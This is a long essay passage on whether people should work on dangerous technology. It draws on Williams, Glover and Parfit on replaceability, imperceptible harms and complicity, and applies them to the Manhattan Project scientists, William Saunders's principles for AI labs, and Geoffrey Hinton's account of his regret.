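Some utilitarians agree that George should refuse but explain this by indirect effects. For instance, weapons work might make him wretched, or his refusal might encourage others to refuse. Williams anticipated both arguments. If utilitarianism says that taking the job is right, then George's guilt about it is a mistake, and it would be odd to let that mistake decide what he should do. Williams compared George's case to a society in which the majority is so prejudiced that the mere presence of a harmless minority distresses it. A utilitarian who counts every bad feeling may have to recommend removing the minority. He can avoid this by ignoring feelings that rest on views he considers irrational, but then he must ignore George's guilt too. Williams also replied that George is too obscure for many people to follow his example.

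The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave more weight to side effects in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something more useful to do, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their research by its social value. His refusal may also make such work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, while a rival who failed to get the post would only complain about the job market. The scientist who refuses can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he instead takes the job and works as slowly as he can without being fired, he will have to deceive his employers every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

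These effects often settle the matter, but Glover admitted that they do not always do so. He imagined a scientist with little standing in his profession, a large family and almost no chance of other work, which is close to George's position. A utilitarian may still have to tell that scientist to accept the job.

A harsher reply is that George is being self-indulgent, because he avoids involvement in the work and lets other people suffer the consequences. Williams thought this charge of "squeamishness" was powerful but begged the question, because it treats George's revulsion as an unpleasant experience to be weighed against other people's more serious troubles. For George, the revulsion expresses a belief that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false.

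Glover thought there was something in this answer, but not much. People can overrule a moral feeling without losing their sense of who they are. Someone horrified by animal experiments, for example, might consider the experiments' value to medicine and decide that he overreacted. Glover was also suspicious of people who take too much interest in their own virtue. He retold a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman whose only good deed was giving a beggar an onion. Her guardian angel holds out the onion to pull her from a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her to escape too, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

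The story is a better criticism of Jim, if he refuses, than of George. Nineteen more people would die if Jim refused. If George refused, his family would face hardship and a keen chemist would do the work instead of a reluctant one, though George has only the older man's word for how keen the rival is.

### A few beans from every plate

Glover noticed that "if I don't do it, someone else will" would excuse far too much. A hired killer or a police torturer could always say that someone else would take the job, and few of us would accept the excuse from either. Yet the flaw in the excuse is hard to identify, especially for people who judge acts by their results. Glover began by separating it from a different excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

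Sometimes that second excuse seems plausible only because the problem is so large. A donation will not end a famine, but if it saves one person, that life is no less important because others remain hungry. In other cases the effect on each person really is tiny. If I run an electric heater during a power shortage, the whole town may lose its supply for a hundredth of a second longer, which nobody will notice.

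Glover's example of what goes wrong is a village where a hundred people are sitting down to lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's meal. The following week the bandits have moral doubts about doing it again, until one of them finds a solution. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit now takes one bean from every plate. The villagers still lose all their food and each bandit still eats a hundred beans, but each bandit can now claim that he has harmed no one.

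Glover concluded that we should treat an unnoticeable harm as a fraction of the noticeable harm it contributes to, which he called the principle of divisibility. If a hundred people's acts together make a noticeable difference, each person has caused a hundredth of it. The principle doesn't apply where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, because a single vote may decide a close result while an extra vote in a landslide changes nothing.

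*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from a Pomona College ethics course, includes a student's objection that a share can be greater than zero and still be too small to make anyone's conduct wrong. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog, but it doesn't follow that each driver is doing wrong. This is a fair point. The bandits are an easy case because each one's thefts add up to a whole lunch. Under the principle, a contributor acts wrongly only if his share is substantial in itself.

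A small share of an enormous harm can still be a large harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has a thousand equally important workers, none of whom it could replace. Together they raise the probability that AI kills all eight billion people by one percentage point. Each worker then raises it by one in 100,000. He can truthfully say that nobody would notice the difference if he left, but his share of the 80 million expected deaths is 80,000.

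He might answer that a chance of one in 100,000 is too small to worry about. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) called this a mistake when the stakes are very high or when people take the chance very often. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. Each of a reactor's many components might have that chance, on any given day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. A country whose reactors contain 100,000 such components would run the one-in-a-million risk a million times in ten days.

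Parfit's version of the bandit case is more disturbing. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end he is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

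Parfit thought that each torturer acts as wrongly as he ever did, and he considered two explanations. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a great deal of pain in total by making a thousand people's pain slightly worse. The second is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that together causes severe suffering. To tell these apart, Parfit imagined that only one torturer turns up for work, on a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes, and presses his button once. Parfit was inclined to think that this man acts wrongly too, but he knew many people who disagreed. He therefore preferred the second explanation, because it shows why the thousand torturers act wrongly without requiring a view about the lone torturer.

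### When someone is waiting to take the job

None of this yet answers George's excuse that someone else will do the job if he doesn't. If a hundred-and-first bandit were waiting outside the village, he would take the place of any bandit who stayed home, and the villagers would lose just as many beans.

Critics usually reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, pointed out that the answer depends on how we describe the act. The result would be terrible if every biologist worked on weapons, but if every biologist offered such work took it only when an equally able colleague would otherwise have taken it, the world would have about as many weapons as before.

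Parfit showed that it is a mistake to judge what I should do by my share of what a group achieves when the group would achieve it without me. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped by rising flood water, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Four people are already willing to do it. I could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten people by myself. If we divide the hundred lives by five, my share of the first rescue is twenty, which is more than ten. But the miners will be saved without me, so I should go and save the ten.

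In a second version, there are only three other rescuers, and I could save fifty people elsewhere. My share is now only twenty-five lives, but all hundred miners will die without me, so I should stay. An indispensable person makes a much bigger difference than her share suggests. The same applies to harm, so a researcher whose project would fail without her cannot excuse herself by saying she was only one of forty people on the team.

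Suppose a single researcher would speed up a project by *c* days, and a replacement would do a fraction *r* of that work if she turned the job down. Her counterfactual effect is then (1 − *r*)*c* days. The figures below are invented, with *c* set to 20.

| Fraction the replacement would do (*r*) | Effect of her taking the job |
|---|---|
| 0 (nobody else could do it) | 20 days faster |
| 0.5 | 10 days faster |
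| 0.9 | 2 days faster |
| 1 (a perfect substitute) | no change |
| 1.2 (a keener substitute) | 4 days slower |

The last row is George's case. Because his rival would work faster than he would, George delays the weapons by taking the job.

The researcher's effect on the risk also depends on how careful she is compared with her replacement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each day of acceleration adds one unit of risk, and that she would find faults whose repair removes five units. With *r* at 0.9, her speed adds two units. If the replacement would also have removed five units, her taking the job raises the risk by two. If he would have removed only one, it lowers the risk by two. If he would have removed eight, it raises the risk by five.

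Whether the result is good or bad can therefore depend on how careful a stranger would have been, and people are poor judges of that. If two candidates each believe that the other is more reckless, at least one is wrong, but both can accept the job with a clear conscience. George at least heard about his rival from the older chemist, who knew the man. But the older chemist wanted George to take the job, so he had good reason to make the rival sound alarming.

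If the would-be replacement doesn't get the job, he may do similar work at another company. One more willing specialist in an industry usually means somewhat more work gets done in total, so a person can be almost perfectly replaceable in her own post and still speed up the field.

How easily scarce specialists can be replaced is partly a factual question, and economists have some evidence about scientists. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, examined the early deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by between 5% and 8% and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay and other colleagues, found that outsiders published more in the dead scientists' fields after such deaths. It seems that the collaborators could not replace the scientists they lost, but that other people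 with other ideas could enter the fields. Neither paper gives a value of *r* for an AI researcher, and both studied stars, which most researchers are not.

Pay is another clue. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. No company would offer that to someone it could easily replace. A researcher who is worth that much to one company may still add little to the field, because the company may mainly want to keep her away from a rival. But anyone who tells her employer that she is irreplaceable, and tells herself that someone else would do the work anyway, should notice the conflict. I am guessing here, without data, but *r* is probably high for a junior engineer whose post attracts hundreds of good applicants, and much lower for the few people who have led the training of a frontier model.

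The value of *r* also depends on what specialists believe about each other. Glover used the term "spirals" for effects that feed on themselves. For example, people sell a currency because others are selling it, which makes still more people sell. Refusals could work the same way. If enough specialists turn down a kind of work, employers have to search longer and pay more, and the next person finds it easier to say no. If everyone thinks refusal is pointless, nobody refuses, and the belief comes true. Goldsmith and Burton (2017), in *Why Teaching Ethics to AI Practitioners Is Important*, report that some AI practitioners would not even sign an open letter asking the United Nations to ban AI weapons, because they thought such weapons were inevitable. Glover admitted that we can rarely tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go. A single refusal probably won't start a spiral, but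 the chance that it will is a reason not to set *r* at exactly 1.

### Complicity when the difference is nil

Some philosophers think that a person who takes the job can still be complicit in what it leads to, even if *r* is one and the replacement would be exactly as careful.

Parfit used a simple case to argue that making no difference is not always an excuse. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be ridiculous to acquit them both. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself harms no one.

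Parfit defined the group as the smallest set of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. He illustrated the limits of this with a poisoner whose victim is certain to die in agony within minutes. A second man saves somebody else's life in the only way he can, by an act that also kills the victim at once and without pain. Parfit held that the second man did nothing wrong and that the poisoner alone is to blame for the death, because the victim would have been safe if the poisoner had acted differently.

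Parfit's test gives a strange result when other people would replace those who refuse. Suppose a thousand people build a dangerous AI system, and a thousand equally able people would have built it if the first thousand had refused. The builders alone could not have prevented it, so the smallest group that could have prevented it includes people who never worked on it. It seems wrong to say that those people helped cause the harm.

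Christopher Kutz avoids this problem in *Complicity* (2000) by arguing that anyone who intentionally takes part in a joint project is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference he makes. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed home. But the crews destroyed it together, and each meant to do its part. On this view, the thousand builders are accountable for what they made, and the people who might have replaced them are not.

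Unlike the bomber crews, who intended to destroy a target, AI researchers do not intend a catastrophe. But they do intend to build the system, and if they believe it may kill a great many people, they are together knowingly exposing others to that risk. This makes them complicit in imposing the risk even if the catastrophe never happens.

The best objection is that none of this helps the people in danger, who care how likely they are to die, not who does the work. The objection is stronger when taking part would lower the risk. If a careful engineer turns down a job to avoid complicity, and a careless one takes it and causes a disaster, the victims could fairly complain that the careful engineer cared more about her own record than about their lives, the same mistake Glover's old woman made with her onion.

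Defenders of complicity can accept this and say that it is one reason among others, as Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin do in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They discuss the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where aid agencies fed hundreds of thousands of people but also fed and strengthened the killers who controlled the camps. An agency that stayed was contributing to something terrible, but staying could still have been right if enough people would have starved without its help.

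In the same way, an engineer who would make AI safer may be right to take the job despite her complicity. The case is weaker for someone who would make no difference, which is what the replaceability argument assumes. Her refusal would not harm the people at risk, and any benefits from the system would arrive without her. Only what the job does for her and her family can weigh against her complicity. George is sick and has no other offer of work, and his children are suffering without it, but most people with an offer from a frontier lab could earn a good living elsewhere.

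## The atomic bomb: scientists who stayed and one who left

The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a choice like the fictional George's, though few of them needed the salary as badly. Many joined because they were afraid that Hitler's Germany would build a bomb first. This is an early case of the race argument, the AI builders' claim that responsible people should build the technology first, and a rare case in which we know how the race ended. The Germans gave up long before the Americans finished, and nearly everyone on the American side kept working.

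### Why they joined

In 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a uranium nucleus can split in two and release a great deal of energy. Physicists in several countries soon saw that one split might set off others, making a bomb possible. One of them was Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian in New York who had fled Nazi Germany. As the blogger dynomight recounts in *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, Szilárd enlisted Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt in 1939, and their letter led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb.

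Joseph Rotblat had the same idea independently. He came from a middle-class Jewish family in Warsaw, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, and was still in Poland in February 1939 when he worked out that a chain reaction could cause a huge explosion within a millionth of a second. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he tried to put it out of his mind because he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might not share his scruples. He was still undecided about what to do that summer. Germany invaded Poland in September, and by the end of the year he was in Liverpool, doing experiments to find out whether a bomb was possible.

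Rotblat never wanted anyone to drop the atomic bomb, even on Germany. He thought that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it, so Britain and its allies needed one too. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes Rotblat as writing that he "convinced" himself of this.

Given what he knew in 1939, that was a good reason to start. Unlike the time traveller at Hitler's cradle, Rotblat could not know how the war would end, and a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been a catastrophe. But a threat of retaliation works only on someone who cares about being hit, and in March 1945 Hitler was ordering the destruction of Germany's own bridges and factories. Rotblat's plan also assumed that the bomb's owners would use it only as a threat, and he had no say in what the United States Army did with it.

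### Rotblat leaves

Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944. He saw at once how much work a bomb required, even for a country with its industry intact, and concluded that Germany probably could not build one. He stayed for most of the year anyway, because he couldn't be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut.

That March, Rotblat had what he called a disagreeable shock, which he describes in the part of his 1985 essay that a museum has republished as *Rotblat Account*. He was staying with James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that he was helping to betray an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat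 that he foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West.

In November 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat immediately asked to leave. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, calls him the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for moral reasons during the war.

The security service answered his request with a thick dossier accusing him of spying and of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he easily disproved the rest. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

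Rotblat's silence limited what his resignation could achieve. Glover thought one refusal might set off others, but that can happen only if people hear about the first. Rotblat's colleagues did not learn his reasons, and according to *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), the public apparently did not hear the story until Rotblat wrote it down forty years later.

The story may also be too simple. According to Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown thinks the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was in a dispute with the British over some French scientists on the project, who wanted to go home and see their old boss, a known communist. Removing everyone on his team who was not British simplified matters for Chadwick, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown adds that for some years afterwards Rotblat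 taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) did warn readers that he had left out personal matters, which he said were not unimportant.

If Brown is right, Rotblat deserves a little less admiration than he usually gets, but his argument for leaving is just as good. He had joined to deter a German bomb, and there was no German bomb, so he had no reason to be there. Anyone else at Los Alamos who had joined for the same reason could have drawn the same conclusion, regardless of how Chadwick viewed their citizenship.

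### Why the others stayed

Rotblat was not allowed to discuss his decision to leave, but he had talked to his colleagues before he made it and talked to many of them later. The reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and felt they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but were afraid of harming their careers. Rotblat thought all these people together were a minority. He wrote that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

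Waiting to object until a test showed that the bomb worked turned out to be a poor plan, because it left scientists only three weeks to persuade a government that had spent years building it. The first explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

The argument about Japan is much stronger. An invasion might have killed a great many people on both sides, and Rotblat recalled that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed some of his colleagues' minds. But this is an argument for using the bomb, which they had joined the project to prevent. Nobody needed to deter Japan from using an atomic bomb, because it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make one, as the CERN Courier points out.

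People may reasonably find new reasons for what they do when the facts change. But a scientist could still have asked himself whether the new reason would have persuaded him to join at the start, and whether he would have left his university in 1942 to build a weapon for destroying Japanese cities. Some would honestly have said yes, but others had stopped asking. Someone who finds a new reason whenever the old one no longer applies is probably staying for some other reason, such as wanting to see the technology work.

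Rotblat did not claim to be better than the scientists who stayed. He wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not promise that he wouldn't do the same again in a similar situation, because people tend to abandon their morals once a war begins.

### Those who tried to limit the bomb's use

Some of the scientists who stayed did object before the bombing. On 11 June 1945, Szilárd, who worked at the project's Chicago laboratory, and several colleagues signed the Franck Report, named after their chairman, the physicist James Franck. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts. They also argued that if it attacked Japan without warning, it would lose public support around the world, start an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement to control such weapons. In the passages that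 dynomight reproduces, they appeal mostly to America's long-term interest and say little about the people in the target cities.

Szilárd went further the day after Trinity, with a petition to President Truman. The signatories accepted that atomic attacks might be effective, but said the United States could not justify attacking Japan with atomic bombs unless it had first published its terms in detail and Japan had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted Truman to decide himself and to weigh the moral responsibilities involved.

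Truman never saw the petition, according to *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay by former OpenAI researcher William Saunders. It got stuck on the way to him, and Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. The two bombs killed at least 150,000 people.

These efforts failed in their immediate aim, but the Franck Report's forecast proved accurate when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. After the war, many of the scientists organised to campaign for international control of nuclear energy. Rotblat gave up weapons research for medical physics and helped to start the Pugwash Conferences, where he again met colleagues from the Manhattan Project who shared his fears. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

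Neither leaving nor staying visibly changed what happened to Hiroshima in 1945. By staying, Szilárd kept access to information and the standing to object, but nobody with power had to listen to him. Someone who stays at an AI company to have a say should find out well in advance who is obliged to listen to them.

Szilárd had helped to start the project but could not control how it ended. Dynomight collects several cases of the same thing happening to earlier inventors. Richard Gatling hoped in 1861 that his rapid-firing gun would save soldiers from battle and disease by making large armies unnecessary. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, wanted to make a weapon so destructive that war would become impossible. In 1932 the Brazilian aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont was horrified to see aeroplanes fighting near his home, although he had once recommended using airships in war. A German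 society of space enthusiasts turned down an army contract the same year, after a fierce internal debate. The army instead hired away the society's best members, starting with the nineteen-year-old Wernher von Braun, and by 1944 German V-2 rockets were falling on London.

Such a list is weak evidence, because anyone can compile one by leaving out anaesthetics and vaccines. Nobel may have been partly right, since fear of nuclear weapons may be one reason there has been no third world war. But the rocket society's refusal is a real example of George's problem, because the army found other people to do the work.

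### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The physicists at least took one risk of total catastrophe seriously before they went ahead. At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei normally stay apart because their positive charges repel each other, but at a high enough temperature they collide so hard that they can fuse, which releases energy. If the bomb started this, the energy might heat nearby air enough for more nuclei to fuse, and the reaction might spread around the world.

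Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of Los Alamos, took the train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, who was on holiday there. Compton wrote in his memoir, quoted by RealClearHistory's *Truman Unleashes Dawn of Atomic Age* (2017), that if there really was a chance of ending humanity, "these bombs must never be made". He thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that risk.

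Even Compton, a leader of the project, accepted a limit to the race argument. He would rather have lost to a rival as bad as Hitler than run a real risk of extinction. But according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he and Oppenheimer decided to continue the work while they calculated the risk.

Hans Bethe, who became the chief theorist at Los Alamos, did a first calculation within days and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller and the physicist Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail. They wrote their best-known account of it with Cloyd Marvin in 1946, a year after Trinity. Bethe insisted, however, that they had settled the matter before the test.

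A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if it releases more energy in each newly heated region than that region loses. Most of the loss comes from X-rays given off by very hot electrons. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away before it can heat the surroundings. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared how fast fusion would produce energy at each temperature with how fast radiation would remove it.

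Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, as much as the most dangerous reaction they had identified. Even so, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, but a bomb could not get near the temperatures where it became small. It would have had to heat a ball of air more than fifty metres in radius, which by their figures would have required the complete consumption of over a thousand tonnes of nuclear material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

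Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler comparison with the stars. A bomb heats the air around it to roughly a million degrees, while he put the centre of the Sun at about twenty million. Even there, the reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. The Sun keeps burning because it is so large that its heat takes a very long time to escape, whereas a small pocket of hot air cools almost immediately.

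These were good arguments, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended by calling for further work, because their reasoning was complicated and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. Physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee made the missing measurements in the 1950s with a purpose-built accelerator. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the calculation had assumed, so the margin of safety was wider than it had shown. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why anyone wanted the data.

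### Three in a million

According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, Compton had decided to go ahead only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. People who write about extinction risks have often treated this figure as the limit that the bomb's makers set themselves.

There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. Nautilus notes that many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. The number is also uncertain, since Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck, who had no scientific training, had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations and so kept worrying long after his colleagues had stopped.

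Bethe objected mainly to giving such odds at all. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities," he wrote, because it was impossible. He had been more cautious soon after the war, when, Time reported, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

He was right that ignition isn't a matter of chance, because nitrogen either burns under those conditions or it doesn't. But the calculation could still contain a mistake, and weapons physicists did make them. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had overlooked how one kind of lithium in the fuel would react. A probability of ignition makes sense as a measure of how much to trust the theory, although it's hard to see how anyone could have known that it was three in a million and not three in a thousand.

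Suppose, though, that Compton did set the limit at three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size to all of them meant an expected loss of about 6,900 lives. A researcher today who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, a little below Evan Hubinger's estimate, accepts an expected loss of about 820 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, nearly 120,000 times as many.

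The comparison ignores what each side hoped to gain and what would happen if they stopped. Compton's number would apply to one test, which he and his colleagues could have cancelled, while the 10% is for the whole industry. The two probabilities also differ greatly in quality, since Compton's supposedly came from nuclear physics and the other is a personal judgement. But even if the 10% were a thousand times too high, the expected loss would still be 820,000 people, more than a hundred times the loss at Compton's limit. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent doesn't help the AI researcher's case either, because burning the atmosphere would have prevented them too.

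The arithmetic also leaves out the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombs, working as designed, killed more than twenty times the number of people expected to die at Compton's limit. The physicists were careful about the accident, which they could study by calculation, but they had very little control over the bombs' deliberate use. Bethe ended his 1946 article by saying that the danger of igniting the ocean was immeasurably smaller than the danger of a war fought with atomic weapons.

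### Saunders's rules for joining and stopping

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams trying to make future systems safe. While there, he sometimes imagined himself as a physicist in the 1940s. He thought he might well have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, and he hoped he would then have resigned like Rotblat or signed Szilárd's petition. He could not be sure, because people in such projects may be biased, badly informed or deceived, so he drew up eight principles meant to work even for someone who is wrong about the situation.

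Before deciding to race, a developer should compare the harm of a rival winning with the risks of racing, and should seriously try alternatives, such as negotiating or attracting the rival's scientists. It should also keep checking how close the rival is, to avoid racing without a real competitor. Saunders suspects that the Allies could have found out sooner how far behind Germany was.

Saunders also argues that people making decisions that might end in disaster should seek the widest legitimate authority they can. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress. Those with much money or power at stake should not decide alone, and he would not rely even on the people who have worked hardest to make a system safe, because they struggle to think critically about its dangers. Decision-makers should also have overwhelming evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks,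 perhaps by ten to one to allow for mistakes, and independent reviewers should check that evidence.

Saunders could accept the Trinity test because he thinks the evidence against ignition was overwhelming. He would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker, and he says a one in 1,000 chance of doom was probably too high. A reader replied that the evidence left reasonable doubt, since the physicist Enrico Fermi and others kept checking the calculations until the day of the test. Saunders's one in 1,000 is over three hundred times the limit Buck attributed to Compton, but a hundredth of a 10% risk.

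His rules for stopping draw most on Rotblat. He says anyone who joins a race should write down beforehand what would make them stop, and plan how to do it. He thinks an AI company could stop trying to make its models more capable and work on making the existing ones more reliable, without sending everyone home. Individuals should watch for signs that their employer is hiding important information or making bad decisions that nobody corrects. If they see such signs, he says, the safest default is to leave.

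Rotblat's case shows how hard the first of these rules is to follow. His condition for leaving was clear, but it depended on secret intelligence about Germany. The historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, wrote that Groves was convinced by early December 1944 that there was no German bomb. According to Norris, Groves tried to limit who knew so that the scientists would keep working. A researcher whose promise to leave depends on facts only her employer knows may never learn that her condition has been met. She would do better to choose a condition she can check for herself, or to name an outsider whose judgement she will accept.

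A researcher who has been shut out of decisions has much less reason to stay for the familiar fear of leaving the work to careless people, because she no longer has the influence that justified staying. Saunders was in that position by the time he resigned. He had proposed changes to OpenAI's leaders and felt that they ignored him.

### How far the parallel holds

The scientists who joined in the early 1940s were racing one identifiable enemy in a declared war. The enemy's defeat would end the race, and everyone would know when it happened. A frontier AI lab has several competitors, and new ones can appear whenever one drops out. Its race may therefore never reach a point like the one at which Rotblat no longer had a reason to work on the bomb, which makes it more important to choose a stopping point in advance.

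It is also less obvious how bad it would be to lose. Saunders thinks some Western labs would handle dangerous AI more responsibly than others, but he is unsure how much more. He fears that an authoritarian state will build it first, but fears even more that both sides will neglect safety to avoid losing. An AI developer may answer that the stakes are higher than they were against Hitler because a careless rival could kill everyone, but that is a reason to race only if the careful developer can build the technology safely. If a nuclear bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, an American one would have done so as well as a German one, and Compton saw that winning would then have been worthless.

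The physicists could also calculate the danger they feared most. They had well-tested laws and a single question, and they could deliberately overestimate the risk and still get a reassuring answer. AI developers have no comparable calculation. Saunders thinks a theory precise enough to estimate the risk is probably out of reach, and that developers will have to rely on tests and on arguments that outside scientists can examine. They do have one advantage, which is that AI systems may fail in small ways before they fail in a large one. The physicists could not test their fear by igniting only a small part of the atmosphere.

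The Manhattan Project belonged to a government, which could keep its scientists quiet but could also have stopped the programme with one order. No AI company can stop the others, and Saunders wants laws that would give the public some say. People who leave an AI company can usually explain why, as several have done. But when Saunders left OpenAI, it was asking departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to undo this after the story came out.

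AI developers can also argue that if they stopped work, people might miss out on cures, a justification the bomb-makers did not have. Nuclear physics had benefits too, and Rotblat spent the rest of his career working on them at a medical college, but that work did not require a bomb. It is harder to say how much of the good expected from AI requires the most powerful and dangerous systems, and developers who appeal to the benefits have to answer that question.

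## Geoffrey Hinton and what regret requires

Rotblat left the bomb project once he learned that his reason for joining it no longer held, whereas Geoffrey Hinton worked on AI for about fifty years and began warning the public about it only when he retired. Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, did as much as anyone to develop neural networks, computer systems that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, roughly as a brain does. Nearly all of today's AI relies on them, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on them. Unlike the people now running AI companies, he can say that for most of his career he did not know what he was helping to make.

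### What he said when he left Google

Hinton left Google in May 2023, ten years after it bought his company for $44 million. He told the *New York Times* that he could not see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing AI. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him as saying that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He probably didn't think much of this defence, since he called it an excuse.

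Hinton's departure from Google was milder than the resignation in protest many people took it for. He has since explained that he had always planned to retire at 75 and only timed his exit so that he could talk freely to the *Times*. He also thought Google had behaved fairly responsibly.

Headlines said that Hinton regretted his life's work. But later that year, The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* reported that he did not, and that he had answered one journalist by sending a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, Je Ne Regrette Rien".

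### Two kinds of regret

Hinton explained himself better in December 2024, at a press conference in Stockholm before he received the Nobel Prize. He said he had no *guilty regret*, which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said, as quoted in CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). But he thought his work might turn out to be unfortunate, because he believed superintelligence was coming sooner than he had expected. He wished he had thought about safety earlier.

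Hinton gave his fullest account a year later to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that while he was developing AI, he thought it would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". He said he would make the same choice again with the same knowledge. In hindsight, he regretted "a bit" that people might not have enough time to work out how to live with AI. He added that many others were working on similar ideas, so his absence might have delayed its development by "a week or two".

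Hinton offers two separate defences. One is that he didn't know about the danger, which would help him even if nobody else could have done the work. The other is that he made almost no difference. This is the replaceability argument that the older chemist made to George, and it would be just as good or bad if Hinton had known everything.

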